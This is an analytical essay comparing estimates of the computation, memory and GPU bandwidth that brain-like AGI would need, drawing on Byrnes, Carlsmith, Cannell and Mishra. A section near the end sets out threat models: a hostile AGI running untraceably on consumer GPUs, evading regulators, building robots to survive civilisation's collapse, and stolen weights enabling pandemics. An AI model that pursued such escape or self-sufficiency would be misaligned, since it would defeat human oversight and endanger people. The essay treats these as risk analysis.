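Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing needs by scaling up from the retina. Moravec's estimate for the retina implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but neural networks that predict how retinal cells respond to natural images imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith trusts these figures less than the mechanistic estimates. He puts the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times his central estimate of 10¹⁵, at under 10%, but he doesn't rule it out. He also warns that the experts who agreed to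 talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

Byrnes takes the low end at nearly every step.

| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 to 1 | nearer 0.1 than 1 |
| Signals per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| FLOP per signal | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

He drops the higher synapse count because he traces it to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation in which every neuron has as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer). He settles on 1 FLOP per signal partly because of a model in which pyramidal cells do little more than simple logic. In a simplified version of that model, a branch of the cell responds when ten neighbouring synapses receive spikes together, and the cell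 responds when any branch does.

Byrnes then argues that even this is more than an AGI would need, because it would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated calculator multiply them, which would be slower by orders of magnitude. In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Computers running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz machine.

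By analogy, Byrnes thinks that running the brain's learning algorithms directly might take a hundredth of the computation needed to simulate its neurons. That would lower the requirement to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s, around 1% of the RTX 4090's 32-bit speed or less. He allows for a smaller reduction and takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a "very conservative upper bound". The card can do 0.83 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 32 bits and 6.6 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits is precise enough, though Cannell objects that the card reaches such speeds only on dense matrices.

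The hundredfold saving is the weakest step, and Byrnes says he states it "without justification". An engineer can replace a simulated calculator with a single multiplication because engineers know what calculators do, but neuroscientists mostly don't know what a given brain circuit does. Carlsmith notes that they have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and still have no simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, where they could record and change anything they liked, and the methods did not reveal how the chip organised its work. Byrnes avoids this problem by assuming that the algorithm is already known. But nobody can yet say how much less computation the algorithm would need than a simulation of the neurons, and without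 the saving the upper bound isn't conservative. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, replied to Byrnes with an estimate of 1,000 operations per synapse per second, which makes 10¹⁷ per second for the brain, or about 150 cards at their 8-bit peak.

### How much an adult brain stores

Byrnes's memory estimate is more unusual. He thinks an adult brain stores only about 10 GB of learned information, a conclusion that surprised him at first.

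Byrnes reaches his estimate by comparing people with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its 175 billion weights take up 700 GB at four bytes each. Byrnes guesses that they could be compressed to 100 GB with little loss, and that the compressed model would still contain 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on. A person's knowledge of such things would then take up about 1 GB. From brain scans and studies of brain damage, he estimates that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores this knowledge. If the rest of the cortex stores information about as densely, the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB.

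As a check, Byrnes calculates how fast a person would have to learn. Storing 100 bits a second, day and night, for 25 years comes to 7.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 9.9 GB, and he thinks this rate is too high if anything. Well-compressed English text takes up roughly one bit per letter, so someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bits a second. But the eyes take in vastly more, and the check doesn't measure how much of it the brain keeps.

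Byrnes's figure of 10 GB is about a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. Carlsmith collected estimates of 0.25 to about 5 bits per synapse, which would give the brain between 3 and 60 TB, or 300 to 6,000 times Byrnes's figure. These are mostly estimates of how finely a synapse's strength can vary, so they measure how much the brain could store, while Byrnes's figure is for what it has learned.

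Byrnes offers several possible explanations for such a large gap. The part of the cortex that first processes vision consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a tiny piece of the visual field. If they all detect edges, each patch has to learn to do so separately, whereas an image-recognition network stores one edge detector and applies it everywhere. This explains only part of the gap, because visual cortex makes up 18% of the whole cortex. More generally, a synapse calculates as well as stores, so a piece of information used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. Byrnes also quotes a commenter called AI_WAIFU, who thinks the brain has far more synapses than it strictly needs because the surplus helps it learn from less data and compensates for neurons that misfire or die. Byrnes takes no strong position on which explanation is right.

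One commenter on the post replied that the comparison with GPT-3 is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already stores everything needed for human-level use of language, when the hardest part of the question is how much capacity that takes. This objection is strong, because Byrnes has counted facts, and a person who knew as many facts as GPT-3 contains might still need much more storage for the skill of using them. The answer also depends directly on the guess that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much knowledge as a person. If it holds only 10 times as much, the brain's total comes to 100 GB.

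Byrnes replied that the commenter was also assuming a conclusion, by inferring that a large capacity must be important because the brain appears to have one. He asked what hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of human knowledge would consist of. Vision, hearing, speech and movement are the obvious candidates, but he thought existing models could do each at least decently after compression to less than 1 GB. The commenter had no list, but suggested that preparing information to guide future behaviour might greatly increase the space it takes up.

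Cannell, as Byrnes understood him, objected that it was implausible for GPT-3 to store 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, because people are more capable. Byrnes thinks people's advantage is in working out how to do something they have never done before, and that this comes from how the brain learns and depends little on how much it has stored. He acknowledges that a reasonable person could disagree, and declines to give his reasons in the post, so readers who don't already share his view of how the brain learns have little reason to accept 10 GB over a much larger figure.

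Byrnes's estimate also leaves little room for temporary information, such as the contents of working memory and a record of which neurons fired recently. He expects this to be small, since the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons. But one byte per neuron would take 20 GB, which together with the 10 GB long-term store would exceed the card's 24 GB. His conclusion therefore requires a program that tracks something more compact than individual neurons. He thinks programmers will do this by working with larger units, such as groups of about 100 neurons.

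### Reading it all a hundred times a second

The card has a bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s, so it can read 10 GB about 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely often enough for thought at human speed, though he has no tight argument for it. A comparison with language models supports him, since a model with 10 GB of weights, serving one user on this card, could write up to 100 tokens in the second it takes a person to say two or three words.

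The card's bandwidth may be too low for it to make full use of its processing power. To perform 10¹⁴ operations a second while fetching 10¹² bytes a second, the card has to perform about 100 operations on each byte it fetches. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes only about two operations per byte, which would limit the card to 2 × 10¹² operations a second, a fiftieth of Byrnes's upper bound. For this kind of work, the card is fast enough only if most of the hundredfold saving is real.

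A program that reused its data heavily would not need the saving, and Byrnes's explanation for the surplus synapses suggests how a program might do that. If the brain keeps a thousand copies of a piece of information because a thousand calculations use it, a GPU could fetch one copy and do all thousand calculations together. This works for finding edges all over a picture, but not for calculations that happen at different moments, because the GPU would have to fetch the information again each time.

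People often need their memories jogged, which gives Byrnes another reason to think that bandwidth will be sufficient. Suppose Alice shows Bob a painting and asks whether it reminds him of anything. Nothing comes to mind until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then he sees the resemblance immediately. If Bob's brain had been comparing the painting with everything he had ever seen, several times a second, it would have found the drawing without help. Byrnes concludes that most of a person's knowledge is dormant at any moment, and that a memory becomes active only if the person was using it recently or another active thought points to it. An AGI that worked the same way would have to read only a small part of its memory for each thought.

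This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bob's brain may have compared the painting with the old drawing and found the match too faint to notice until Alice's hint strengthened it. Byrnes presents the dormant-memory idea only as a possibility that depends on how AGI algorithms turn out to work. Latency, at least, would not be a great difficulty. Following a pointer from one memory to the next takes a few hundred nanoseconds, so a chain of a million steps would take about a third of a second.

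### The corrections of 2024

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections to the post. One came from a commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, who had pointed to people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised 9,000 books (12,000 in another version) almost word for word. Zarncke counted one megabyte per book, or 9 GB. Byrnes thought that efficient compression might reduce this to about 3 GB, but Peek had also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. If one man could use several gigabytes for books alone, a limit of 10 GB for everything a brain stores seemed too low, so Byrnes raised it to 100 GB.

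The card can still read 100 GB ten times a second but can hold only a quarter of that, so capacity runs out before bandwidth does. The table shows the effect of larger memory estimates, up to the 10 to 100 TB that Byrnes thinks an AGI might need if counting synapses is the right method.

| Memory needed | RTX 4090s needed to hold it | Full reads per second with one card's bandwidth | Full reads per second with all the cards |
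|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 GB | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 TB | 417 | 0.1 | 42 |
| 100 TB | 4,167 | 0.01 | 42 |

The last column never falls below 42 because each card can read all 24 GB of its memory 42 times a second. Any group of cards large enough to hold a mind can therefore read all of it at least that often. Memory bandwidth is the tighter limit only if the mind has to consult everything it knows more than 42 times a second. A large group of cards would also have to exchange results quickly enough, though.

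A gaming computer could keep the other 76 GB in its ordinary memory, but the link to the card carries only about 32 GB/s, so reading all of it would take 2.4 seconds. This arrangement would work at human speed only if most memories lay dormant. Five cards, which would have cost about $8,000 at the launch price, could hold all 100 GB. One Nvidia Rubin, the data-centre chip of 2026, could hold that amount nearly three times over and read it about 190 times a second. The correction weakens the claim about one gaming card but barely affects the broader claim that a mind needs little hardware.

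Byrnes left his probabilities unchanged, saying in a footnote that he had already allowed plenty of room for error. This is fair for bandwidth, but he doesn't work through the limit on memory capacity. A 24 GB card could hold only a little over twice the original estimate. Since 100 GB is his upper limit, the true figure could still fit, but a 75% probability now looks high for a single card.

The other correction concerns the difference between what a brain has learned and how much it could store. A language model with 100 billion weights that has trained on a single word has a large capacity and almost no knowledge. Byrnes had seen the brain's unused capacity as mostly waste, but came to think it helps with learning. In this view, a small part of the cortex contains the model of the world that a person believes and acts on. The rest keeps track of a vast number of small hypotheses, nearly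 all false, in case enough evidence gradually builds up for one to be taken seriously. This would explain why engineers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

The distinction matters because Byrnes expects any real AGI to keep learning while it works, so it could not simply discard the hypotheses. He replies that they are used for less than 1% of the signals crossing synapses, since he thinks the cortex updates itself only when something surprises it. The other 99% could use a much smaller, compressed store. By his figures, 1% of the brain's signals is 10¹¹ to 10¹² per second. If each one reads a byte and writes it back, the traffic is 0.2 to 2 TB/s, which is near the card's limit of 1 TB/s even if the fetches are perfectly efficient. The hypotheses must still be stored even if the program rarely consults them,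 and at one byte per synapse they would take up 100 TB.

Byrnes suspects that if engineers can compress an oversized network by 99.9%, they can also find a way to update the compressed version directly. He points out that mathematicians can already calculate, with finite memory, how an infinitely large network would learn. The commenter who had raised the issue of capacity replied that the resources this method needs grow with the square of the number of training examples, making it useless for large datasets. Whether a less demanding method exists is an open question, and the case for a gaming computer is much weaker for an AGI that learns as it goes than for one whose weights are fixed.

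### Why Byrnes stops at 75%

Byrnes lists the most likely ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The first is that researchers might miss some principle the brain uses to save computation and make up for it with scale. The second is that he, or everyone, has failed to think of some consideration. The third is that his argument about memory is confused and counting synapses was right after all. He gives a low weight to the chance that AGI will arrive in a needlessly complicated form, with only one small part needed, and that nobody will remove the rest within three years. He also mentions Cannell's view that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs, mainly for their memory. Cannell's criticism of a draft led Byrnes to lower his probabilities slightly before publishing.

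His leading doubt is therefore about software. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) is more definite. He predicts that a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI will appear suddenly once someone discovers a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he cites the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. On this view, neither the large machines that run today's language models nor the successes of those models are evidence about the 2023 estimate, because it concerns a different kind of algorithm. Nobody has published that algorithm, and the brain is its only working example.

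### Hardware that is already in people's homes

If Byrnes is right, forecasters can't use hardware trends to predict when AGI will arrive, because the necessary hardware has been on sale since 2022. The date depends on when someone finds the algorithm. The Metaculus forecasters' median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would also be at least 3,000 times too high. Byrnes speculates that they assumed no important improvements in algorithms between now and AGI. He also notes that their question sets a much lower bar than matching von Neumann, and that a very large language model might clear that lower bar by brute force.

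Regulators could plausibly keep track of an AGI that needed thousands of high-end GPUs in one place, but without extraordinary surveillance they could not monitor one that ran on a single gaming card. Byrnes wrote in early 2023 that people had apparently bought 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly for gaming computers at home. Some people in AI safety hope that AGI will come early, before the world has built up a large stock of chips that could run it. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason to prefer shorter timelines. Byrnes thinks it is already too late for that argument to be very persuasive.

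He also considers what a hostile AGI could do without people. An AGI that fits on one GPU might control a robot that builds more robots from salvaged parts, and so survive the collapse of civilisation. If controlling each robot took 10,000 GPUs, this plan would fail, and the AGI would have a reason to keep human industry going.

Training an AGI might be easier to control than running one. But Byrnes thinks people could train one on untraceable hardware too, if raising an AGI takes only twenty times the computation of a year's work, as raising a human engineer does. That would still take more than one gaming computer. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about 6 × 10²² operations, which would take one RTX 4090 about 24 years at its 32-bit peak. About 290 cards could do it in a month if the links between them were fast enough and the AGI could learn from many experiences at once. The cards would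 cost under half a million dollars at the launch price.

One commenter argued that this is what matters, because rules on large training runs could delay AGI until secret training became practical. Byrnes replied that the weights of a trained AGI would leak sooner or later, and that modifying a stolen one would take far less computation than training a new one. He also doubts that the large AGIs of responsible organisations would keep the small ones in check, because whether an AGI could create a pandemic depends on its own abilities and not on how it compares with the largest AGI in the world. He points out that governments full of clever people have not managed to ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous.

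## The case that bandwidth is far too low for a brain-sized network

Byrnes's gaming card is adequate only if a mind takes up very little memory. Jacob Cannell thinks a mind running on GPUs would need roughly one stored number for each synapse in the brain, thousands of times more than the card can hold. According to Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Cannell has blogged about AI and neuroscience on and off since 2010, more recently while running a startup. The two argued at length over the hardware estimate, and both made some concessions.

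### Weights that stay where they are

*Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) argues that the brain is about as good as a conventional learning machine running on 10 watts can be. Cannell thinks much of the brain's work amounts to multiplying vectors by matrices, which GPUs do badly. The best flat circuit for the job is a grid of crossed wires with a small device at each crossing. Each number in the vector becomes a voltage on a horizontal wire. Each device stores one weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. The current through a device equals voltage times conductance, so the device does the multiplication, and each vertical wire adds the currents that flow into it. The circuit uses every weight in the matrix at once without moving any of them.

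A synapse uses its strength in the same place it stores it, so Cannell estimates that the brain performs about one operation per byte, compared with about 1,000 for a 2022 GPU.

A GPU has to move each weight about 3 cm from its memory chips. Cannell calculated the energy this would take for a network with 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses of 5 bits each, or 10¹⁵ bits in total. Moving one bit by one nanometre takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so reading the whole network once takes about 3,000 joules, and reading it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only its neurons' outputs over such distances. Because it has thousands of synapses for each neuron, Cannell estimates that this reduces the energy needed about 10,000-fold.

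Byrnes replied that energy hardly matters. If a chip used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost about $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. At the same price, Cannell's 300 kilowatts would cost $30 an hour. That is still cheap for a scientist of von Neumann's ability, so electricity alone doesn't make the GPU inadequate, and the number of GPUs matters more.

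### From synapses to graphics cards

Both writers accept about 10¹⁴ signals per second as a reasonable figure for the brain. The RTX 4090 seems to have plenty of processing power, since it can do 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 8 bits, but Cannell objected in a reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that it reaches this speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, which have a number in every position. Even neighbouring neurons in the cortex mostly don't connect to one another, so a dense matrix covering them would have at least ten entries for each real synapse, nearly all of them zeros.

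The card would also have to work through the whole matrix at every time step, whether or not the neurons had fired. Cannell assumes 100 steps a second, because that is about the fastest that neurons fire, although the typical neuron fires less than once a second. The total is:

10¹⁴ synapses × 10 matrix entries per synapse × 100 steps per second = 10¹⁷ operations per second

About 150 RTX 4090s could do this at their peak speed. Cannell thinks the cerebellum would be even harder to simulate than the cortex, because its connections are sparser.

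A programmer could avoid most of this arithmetic by skipping the zeros and the silent neurons, but then almost every operation would need a different weight from memory. At one byte per weight, 10¹⁴ signals a second require 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is the memory bandwidth of about 100 cards. Cannell's objection to Byrnes is that one card has too little processing power to do all the arithmetic and too little bandwidth to skip most of it.

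Cannell called the 10¹⁷ figure a naive count in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment") and suggested that the functional equivalent might be 10¹⁶. An artificial neuron can output any of many values at each step, whereas a biological one either fires or doesn't, so an artificial network may well be able to do the same work in fewer steps.

Mishra (2026), in *The Dimensionality Gap*, gets a bandwidth requirement about 50 times higher than Cannell's from a similar calculation:

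bandwidth = neurons × spikes per second × synapses per neuron × bytes per signal

Mishra uses 86 billion neurons, one spike per second, 7,000 synapses per neuron and 8 bytes per signal (4 to read the weight and 4 to update the receiving cell). The result is 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second, the bandwidth of about 1,400 H100s. But these inputs imply 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, while the same paper puts the brain's total at about 10¹⁴, so the result is six times too high by the paper's own count. The other factor of eight comes from the bytes per signal.

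At 0.1 spikes per second, Mishra's requirement falls to 140 times the memory bandwidth of one H100. Mishra expects a single chip to take 20 to 30 years to reach that bandwidth, but 140 H100s would already provide it, as long as they could exchange signals quickly enough. Mishra acknowledges that a large enough cluster could get past the limits, and that they apply to copying the brain and may not apply to other kinds of AI.

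### A thousand copies at human speed

A hundred RTX 4090s would have enough bandwidth but could hold only 2.4 TB, far less than the 125 TB (10¹⁵ bits) in *Brain Efficiency*. Cannell wrote that one GPU of 2021 had enough processing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory required. It would take about 1,000 GPUs to hold the network. They would have 1,000 times the processing power that one copy needs, so Cannell concluded that they could run about 1,000 copies.

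An engineer who works on accelerators made a similar estimate in the comments on Byrnes's post. The engineer assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, which gives 68 TB of weights. The engineer thought 48 data-centre GPUs would be enough for the arithmetic, but they would hold only about 5% of the weights, so the machine would need 960 GPUs to store them all. It might cost $50 million, which the engineer thought an AI company could easily afford.

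The sweep time prevents the spare processing power from making one copy think 1,000 times faster. Suppose the network fills the memory of every card in the cluster. To advance the network by one time step, each card has to read all the weights it holds, which takes an RTX 4090 about 24 milliseconds. At Cannell's 100 steps a second, a step should take 10 milliseconds, so the cluster would run at about 40% of the brain's speed. Faster arithmetic units would not help, because reading the weights would take just as long. But once a weight is on the chip, the card has time to use it in hundreds of operations, so it can batch copies of a mind the way it would batch users, applying the same weight to hundreds of other copies.

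Cannell has said that adding more GPUs would allow more copies of the network but wouldn't make it run faster. This is too strong as a claim about memory bandwidth. Splitting one network across more GPUs gives each GPU less to read from memory, and the links between GPUs then limit the speed.

Cannell's figure of 1,000 copies also conflicts with his later estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. A thousand GPUs performing 10¹⁵ operations per second each would total 10¹⁸, enough for only ten copies. At 10¹⁶ per brain, they could run 100. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* gives a range of 100 to 1,000 agents, and the top of that range is possible only if a brain needs no more than 10¹⁵.

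Each copy also needs its own memory for what it is currently thinking about. Cannell estimates this at 10 GB at least and perhaps 100 GB. For 1,000 copies, that comes to 10 to 100 TB, about as much as the shared weights.

The cost of running each mind depends heavily on how many copies share the same weights. At the early-2023 price of under $10 an hour for eight A100s, 1,000 A100s would cost up to $1,250 an hour. If they ran 1,000 copies, each would cost about $1.25 an hour. If they ran ten, each would cost about $125. A single mind that shared its weights with no others would cost as much as the whole cluster. By the cost standard, a GPU cluster might therefore be adequate for a workforce of near-identical minds but inadequate for one unusual mind.

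Cannell was optimistic that such a system could be built. In 2022 he thought that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train about 1,000 brain-sized agents on about as many GPUs in a month, for about $1 million. Together the agents would accumulate 83 years of experience. He regarded missing knowledge as the main obstacle to early AGI. His argument about ratios mostly concerns the form AGI would take and how efficiently it would run.

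### Capacity runs out before bandwidth

At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 TB, which would fill about 4,200 RTX 4090s. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the brain uses each synapse once every 1 to 10 seconds, while each card can read its entire memory in 0.024 seconds. The cluster therefore has 42 to 420 times the bandwidth it needs, if it fetches only the weights that signals use. Neither Cannell nor Byrnes makes this calculation.

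The card therefore has too much bandwidth for its memory in this job. A card with the same bandwidth and 1 to 10 TB of memory would be a better match. Its sweep time would be 1 to 10 seconds, close to the one-second time constant Moravec found in older computers. Mishra's larger numbers lead to the same conclusion. Storing 6 × 10¹⁴ weights of 4 bytes each would take about 30,000 H100s, which together have 21 times the bandwidth Mishra calls for.

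The table shows how many RTX 4090s each requirement would take on its own.

| Requirement | Amount | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one operation per signal | 10¹⁴ operations/s | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic, dense matrices at 100 steps per second | 10¹⁷ operations/s | 151 |
| Bandwidth, one byte per signal | 10¹⁴ bytes/s | 99 |
| Capacity, one bit per synapse | 12.5 TB | 521 |
| Bandwidth, 32 bytes per signal | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes/s | 3,175 |
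| Capacity, one byte per synapse | 100 TB | 4,167 |
| Bandwidth, every synapse read 100 times per second | 10¹⁶ bytes/s | 9,921 |

At one byte per synapse, only the last row requires more cards for bandwidth than for capacity. It applies to a program that reads the whole network at every step, as a GPU running many copies would have to. If 1% of neurons fire in each step and 1,000 copies are thinking about different things, nearly every weight will be in use by at least one of them.

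The table has a row for 32 bytes because GPUs can't efficiently fetch one byte at a time. An Nvidia card reads at least 32 neighbouring bytes, and if it uses only one of them, the other 31 are wasted. This would reduce the cluster's usable bandwidth from 42–420 times what the network needs to 1.3–13 times. Mishra is more pessimistic and says scattered accesses reach only 1 to 10% of a GPU's peak bandwidth. At 1%, with every synapse active once a second, the cluster would have less than half the bandwidth it needed.

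A programmer could reduce the waste by storing all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together. When the neuron fired, the card would read about 1,000 bytes in a row. But the program would have to record where each synapse leads, which takes 37 bits in a network of 86 billion neurons. With five bytes for the destination and one for the weight, the network would grow to 600 TB and fill 25,000 cards, unless the wiring was regular enough to compress. The cards would also have to send the results to the receiving neurons, many of them on other cards, so some of the demand for bandwidth would move from memory to the interconnect.

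Newer hardware reduces the capacity problem but doesn't remove it. About 350 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or five 72-chip racks, could hold 100 TB. At one bit per synapse, the network would fit in a single rack. That is far beyond a home computer but tiny compared with the clusters companies use to train language models.

### Does a small memory cost more computation?

All of this assumes that the machine has to store every synapse. Byrnes thinks a person's knowledge would fit in 10 GB, or at most 100 GB. Cannell had argued in *Brain Efficiency* that a learning machine must at least store the history of what it has observed. He estimated that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, counting 10 billion moments and a compressed image of about 100,000 bits for each. This matched his estimate of the synapses' storage capacity, which he thought was probably no coincidence. But people forget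 nearly all of those images, so the match is little evidence of how much they need to store.

Cannell used a different argument in his replies to Byrnes. He granted that the brain's true information capacity is probably much smaller than 10¹⁴ bytes, but said this has nothing to do with the size of an efficient circuit. In his view, circuits that save time and energy "are never also efficient in terms of information compression".

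Cannell's example comes from computer graphics. A program can store a three-dimensional scene in the weights of a small neural network called a neural radiance field. To find out what is at one point in the scene, the program has to run the whole network, using every weight. It could instead store the scene in a tree or a table and find the answer in a few steps, but this would take far more memory. Cannell thinks the brain uses the larger, faster form, and that a compressed version would need more computation.

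The trade-off between memory and computation is real, but it has exceptions. An image-recognition network that stores one edge detector and applies it to every patch of an image does no more arithmetic than one that stores a separate copy for each patch. Deleting weights that do nothing can save both memory and computation.

The trade-off might suit GPUs, which are short of memory but often have more arithmetic capacity than they can use. The RTX 4090's 8-bit balance is over 300 times what vector-matrix multiplication needs, so a compact network could use 300 times as many operations per byte without slowing the card down, if the card could do them while the data was on the chip. Cannell's argument is therefore a problem for Byrnes only if compression requires many more operations than that, or if the extra steps have to happen at different times.

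#### GPT-3 and the language areas

Byrnes tested Cannell's idea by comparing GPT-3 with the parts of the cortex that do similar work. If the brain used so many synapses to save computation, it should need much less computation per thought than GPT-3 does. Byrnes assumed that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds and corresponds to one forward pass through GPT-3, which produces an output, and one backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. He estimated that the two passes take 3 × 10¹¹ operations. If the cortex performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and a tenth of it does this kind of work, a thought takes the brain 3 × 10¹² operations. By this estimate, GPT-3 uses a tenth as much computation per thought as the brain, which is the opposite of what Cannell's idea predicts.

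Cannell recalculated GPT-3's total as about 8 × 10¹¹ and the brain's as 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹², and concluded that the two were about the same, given the uncertainty. Cannell's correction seems right, since the usual rule of six operations per weight for each training token gives about 10¹² operations per token for GPT-3. But Byrnes's argument still works if the totals are equal, because even a tenth of the brain's synapses is 10¹³, nearly 60 times the number of weights in GPT-3, and they don't appear to save any computation. The comparison depends on the assumption that a token is equivalent to 0.3 seconds of human thought, which neither Byrnes nor Cannell defends in detail.

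Cannell also pointed out that GPT-3 would run far less efficiently on a GPU than these counts suggest, because generating text for one user is mostly vector-matrix multiplication. Still, at one byte per weight, generating a token every 0.3 seconds would require reading about 580 GB of weights per second. One RTX 4090 has enough bandwidth for that, though storing the weights would take eight.

They also disagreed about whether GPT-3 and the brain's language areas do the same thing. Cannell called it uncontroversial that they do, and cited experiments in which researchers used the internal activity of language models to predict the brain activity of people reading or listening. In one, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the best models predicted people's responses about as well as the noise in the measurements allowed. Byrnes listed several researchers who he thought would disagree,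 among them Jeff Hawkins, Josh Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker. He argued that such experiments can't distinguish between two systems that learn similar features in different ways. If the visual cortex were really a convolutional network (one that reuses its weights across the image), scientists who knew only about fully connected networks would find plenty of evidence that it was fully connected. This is a fair objection, but it weakens Byrnes's own estimate of human memory, which relies on comparing GPT-3 with the same brain areas.

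#### Synapses in exchange for data

Cannell's best answer was about how the brain learns. Researchers have found that a language model's performance depends in a regular way on its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Under these scaling laws, a developer can, within limits, reach the same performance with a larger model and less data, or a smaller model and more data. Cannell estimated that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and that a person's language areas perform 10²¹ to 10²² while the person grows up, on nearly 1,000 times less text. He concluded that the brain works like a much larger network with a much shorter training. An animal can grow more synapses more easily than it can gain more years of experience. Companies that train language models have little memory and plenty of text, so they build smaller models and train them for longer.

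This explains the surplus synapses better than the idea that they save computation. But it also weakens the case that AGI needs as many synapses as the brain has. If the brain is large because childhood is short, a developer with the whole internet to train on can use a smaller network, and Cannell says developers already do. He wrote in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* that AGI might well be possible with "smaller brains", though he treated human size as a reasonable baseline.

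The requirement applies again if an AGI must learn from little data after training, for example when working on a scientific problem nobody has written about. Byrnes called this version of the argument coherent but thought it mostly wrong. He took it more seriously in June 2024, when he corrected his view of the brain's spare capacity. He wrote that the correction had turned a vague worry about what Cannell might have understood into a specific worry that memory bandwidth might be "a huge constraint after all".

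### What newer models have changed

Mixture-of-experts models support Cannell's claim that a larger, sparser network can do more with less computation. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small part of the network selects a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its developers accepted a large memory to reduce the computation per token, and Cannell says evolution produced a similar tradeoff.

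These models also weaken his estimate that sparse networks run 1,000 times less efficiently on GPUs. Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 consists of tens of millions of weights stored together, so the GPU can skip the idle experts and still multiply dense matrices. The penalty applies to networks whose zeros are scattered like the brain's, and nobody has shown that human-level ability requires that kind of sparsity. At four tokens a second, roughly the speed of human speech, DeepSeek-V3 uses data equal to about a fifth of its weights each second. That is within the brain's range of 10 to 100%, so hardware serving a single user at that speed would also run short of memory capacity long before bandwidth.

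Small models are evidence against the idea that a compact network must use computation less efficiently. Google's Gemma 2 2B, released in 2024, has 2.6 billion weights and was trained partly by distillation, which means imitating a larger model's outputs. It correctly answers just over half the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while GPT-3 scored 44%. Gemma uses less than a sixtieth of GPT-3's memory and less than a sixtieth of its computation per token. The comparison favors Gemma, because some of the exam's questions may have leaked into its training data and GPT-3 was trained on little text for its size. Still, the extra work of making Gemma compact was done during training and isn't repeated for each answer.

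Cannell's prediction about model size has held up poorly. In *Brain Efficiency*, he inferred from the scaling laws that a language model would need somewhat more than 10¹⁴ weights to reach rough human parity on benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, a January 2025 model, has 671 billion weights, less than a hundredth of that number. It scored 90.8% on MMLU, slightly above the exam makers' estimate of 89.8% for human specialists. Matching specialists on an exam is much easier than reaching human-level AGI, but Cannell's prediction was about benchmarks of this sort.

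Cannell also doubted that transformers in their 2022 form would lead to AGI, because of how they make up for low memory bandwidth. A transformer learns from about 1,000 time steps at once, so no layer can use the later layers' results from any of those steps. At the brain's 100 steps a second, this is like waiting ten seconds to build on one's own last thought. Cannell expected that letting a model write notes to itself would help somewhat. Since late 2024, developers have done a version of this by training models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This gives the model access to its earlier conclusions, but the model has to write them one token at a time, which is the kind of work where memory bandwidth matters most.

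Language models still train on far more text than a person takes in. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 1,000 times the 10 billion words that Cannell thinks an older person has taken in. Small models have become good by training on even more text relative to their size, so their success isn't evidence that a small network could learn as much as a person does from as little data. If learning that efficiently does take 10¹⁴ adjustable weights, each AGI that learned separately would need its own 350 Rubins.

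## What graph benchmarks and brain simulations show about communication

Cannell's and Byrnes's estimates use the bandwidth that manufacturers advertise. If a brain-sized network were spread over thousands of processors, they would constantly exchange tiny messages, nearly all going to different places. A machine may do this much more slowly than its specifications suggest. Computer scientists have a benchmark for a similar task, following links through enormous networks. Neuroscientists have also simulated networks of up to 86 billion neurons on supercomputers. These simulations are the most direct test so far of whether the links between processors are good enough.

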